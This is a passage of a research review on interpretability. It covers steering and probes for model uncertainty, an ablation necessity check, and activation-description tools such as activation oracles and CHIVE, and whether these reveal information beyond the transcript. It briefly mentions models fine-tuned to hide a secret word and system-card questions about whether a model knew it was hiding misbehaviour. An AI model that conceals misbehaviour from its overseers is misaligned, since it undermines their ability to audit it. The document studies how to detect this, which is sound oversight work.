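In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions and pushed them towards a direction for "unknown". Each model had already given one greedy answer and five sampled answers. If none of the six was correct, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the greedy answer, and confident when at least four did. Steering increased the share of "I don't know" replies by:

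| Errors and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Pushing along the "unknown" direction had a much larger effect than random pushes with the same side effect, which shows that the direction is special. The difference between uncertain and confident errors doesn't show this, because stronger random pushes also changed uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

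Steering recovered little hidden knowledge. Where the greedy answer was wrong but a sampled answer was right, steering with the "unknown" direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers in the three models, while steering with a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These groups had only 33 to 71 questions each.

The study also compared a probe with an output-only baseline, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token. The probe was better at identifying questions with at least one correct answer among the six. This held in all three models when abstentions were included, and in Llama and Gemma for wrong answers alone. But the probe was no better than entropy at separating uncertain errors from confident ones in any model. The probe had labels that the entropy score lacked. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so part of the probe's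 advantage may come from predicting when the model will abstain.

### A proposed necessity check

A 2026 forum proposal would require ablation before anyone treats a probe's direction as something the model uses. The researcher computes the mean difference twice, once as usual and once after removing the main direction of variation within the classes. The researcher keeps the ordinary version if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, and the adjusted version otherwise. The researcher then removes the chosen direction from the model's activations at every token. The direction fails if the 95% interval for the change in behaviour includes zero or the change goes the wrong way.

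The adjustment can reverse the effect of an ablation. In Gemma 2, removing the ordinary direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 points, while removing the adjusted one lowered it by 17. Across 22 test cells, the procedure found a working direction in 17 and gave a warning in the other five, which is a perfect result by the proposal's standard.

That score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 0.80 threshold was chosen using the same cells and ablation seems to determine both the procedure's verdict and the correct answer. The tests also cover only refusal and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The check is sensible and takes few resources to run, but it needs testing on new models and behaviours.

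### When a second model describes the activations

The design of tools that put activations into words can create a model mismatch. Their descriptions may reflect the studied model's knowledge, but they may also come from the prompt, recovered from the hidden states, or from the describing model's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these sources. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internals but not from prompting it.

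Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a model without further training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. The questions covered facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
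|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

These questions therefore can't show that the tools convey privileged information. To test for it directly, Li and colleagues taught a model invented facts about invented people. Neither tool recovered any of these facts, although the model had learned them.

In a later version, each attribute had at most ten possible values, and the describing model learned about the invented people too. Averaging the published results over six attributes gives:

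| Method | Both models learned the facts | Only the describing model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| LIT | 24% | 27% |

The tools did just as well when the studied model had learned nothing about these people. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, but guesses don't come from the studied model either. However, a linear probe averaged only 25% when both models had learned the facts, so the tools may have had little readable knowledge to find.

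### Evidence that descriptions can add something

The best counter-evidence comes from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer many kinds of questions about activations. The researchers trained one on about a million examples and applied it to 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used Gemma's internals.

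The word wasn't in the input text, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge explains this result well, so the activations probably did give the oracle some privileged information. But a secret added by fine-tuning may be easier to find than the cause of an ordinary answer.

Oracles can also have the same output problems as other language models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that one oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83 on a sycophancy test, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Free text can also lose information. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that when the possible secret words were known in advance, scoring each candidate was more accurate than using free text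 for all four oracles they tested. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it. For this reason, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) measures separately whether the activations contain a concept and whether the oracle names it.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits activation description into two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from a hidden state without seeing the question, and another answers using only the reconstruction. A reader can then check which step an error came from. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. But the first step tries to recover text that anyone with the prompt already has, and the reconstructing model can still invent details.

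Running the describing model in four ways would help to separate the possible sources of an answer:

| What the describing model gets | What a correct answer may come from |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Its own knowledge, or a guess |
| The question and the prompt text | Its own knowledge or the prompt |
| The question and the activations | Either of those, or the studied model |
| The question and activations from a copy that learned a different answer | The studied model, if the description changes to match |

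The last condition is the most informative, because the prompt and the describing model stay the same while the studied model's knowledge changes.

### CHIVE and the transcript-only agent

A description can be accurate and still add nothing to what a reader already knows. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested for this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). They used CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and edits prompts to see what causes it.

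In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed a and b.

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In positive cases, the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and in negative cases by at most 15. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. Besides an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder, the tools included a natural-language autoencoder, which describes individual activations in free text. The AUCs over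 1,294 cases were:

| Agent's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any agent, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or showing more token positions didn't help Opus either.

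The transcript-only agent is the right baseline because the agents with tools read the same transcript, so any improvement over it comes from the tool. Chance would be a misleading baseline. In a subset of cases, the transcript-only agent predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.77, and adding clues from the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions improved this by only 0.001. The clues alone had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for chance.

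The tools changed the agents' predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't. This is mostly a change in its threshold for predicting an effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the feature caused the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement of that link.

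### What the null result leaves open

CHIVE's result may reflect tools that fail to extract useful information about causes from the activations, or agents that use those tools badly, so it doesn't show that the information is absent. Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read but not intervene, because an agent that could edit the prompt could run the experiment itself. They therefore don't know how high a score is possible without intervening. The proposed causes also came from an investigator that worked from conversations and prompt edits, so the test may rarely have included causes that only the activations would suggest.

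Defenders of these tools often say they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but the tool's suggestions were less surprising than they might have seemed.

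One study tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The test is well matched, but it covers only one pair of models, and an earlier study of the same pair did find privileged access on a narrower task.

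Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post on CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues point out that these reports often concern what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding misbehaviour. CHIVE mostly tested simpler behaviours and asked what caused them. But a claim about belief often implies a claim about cause. For example, the claim that a model thought an action was allowed is reassuring mainly if the model would otherwise have refused. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also suggest stating which evidence was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool, because most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only comparison.
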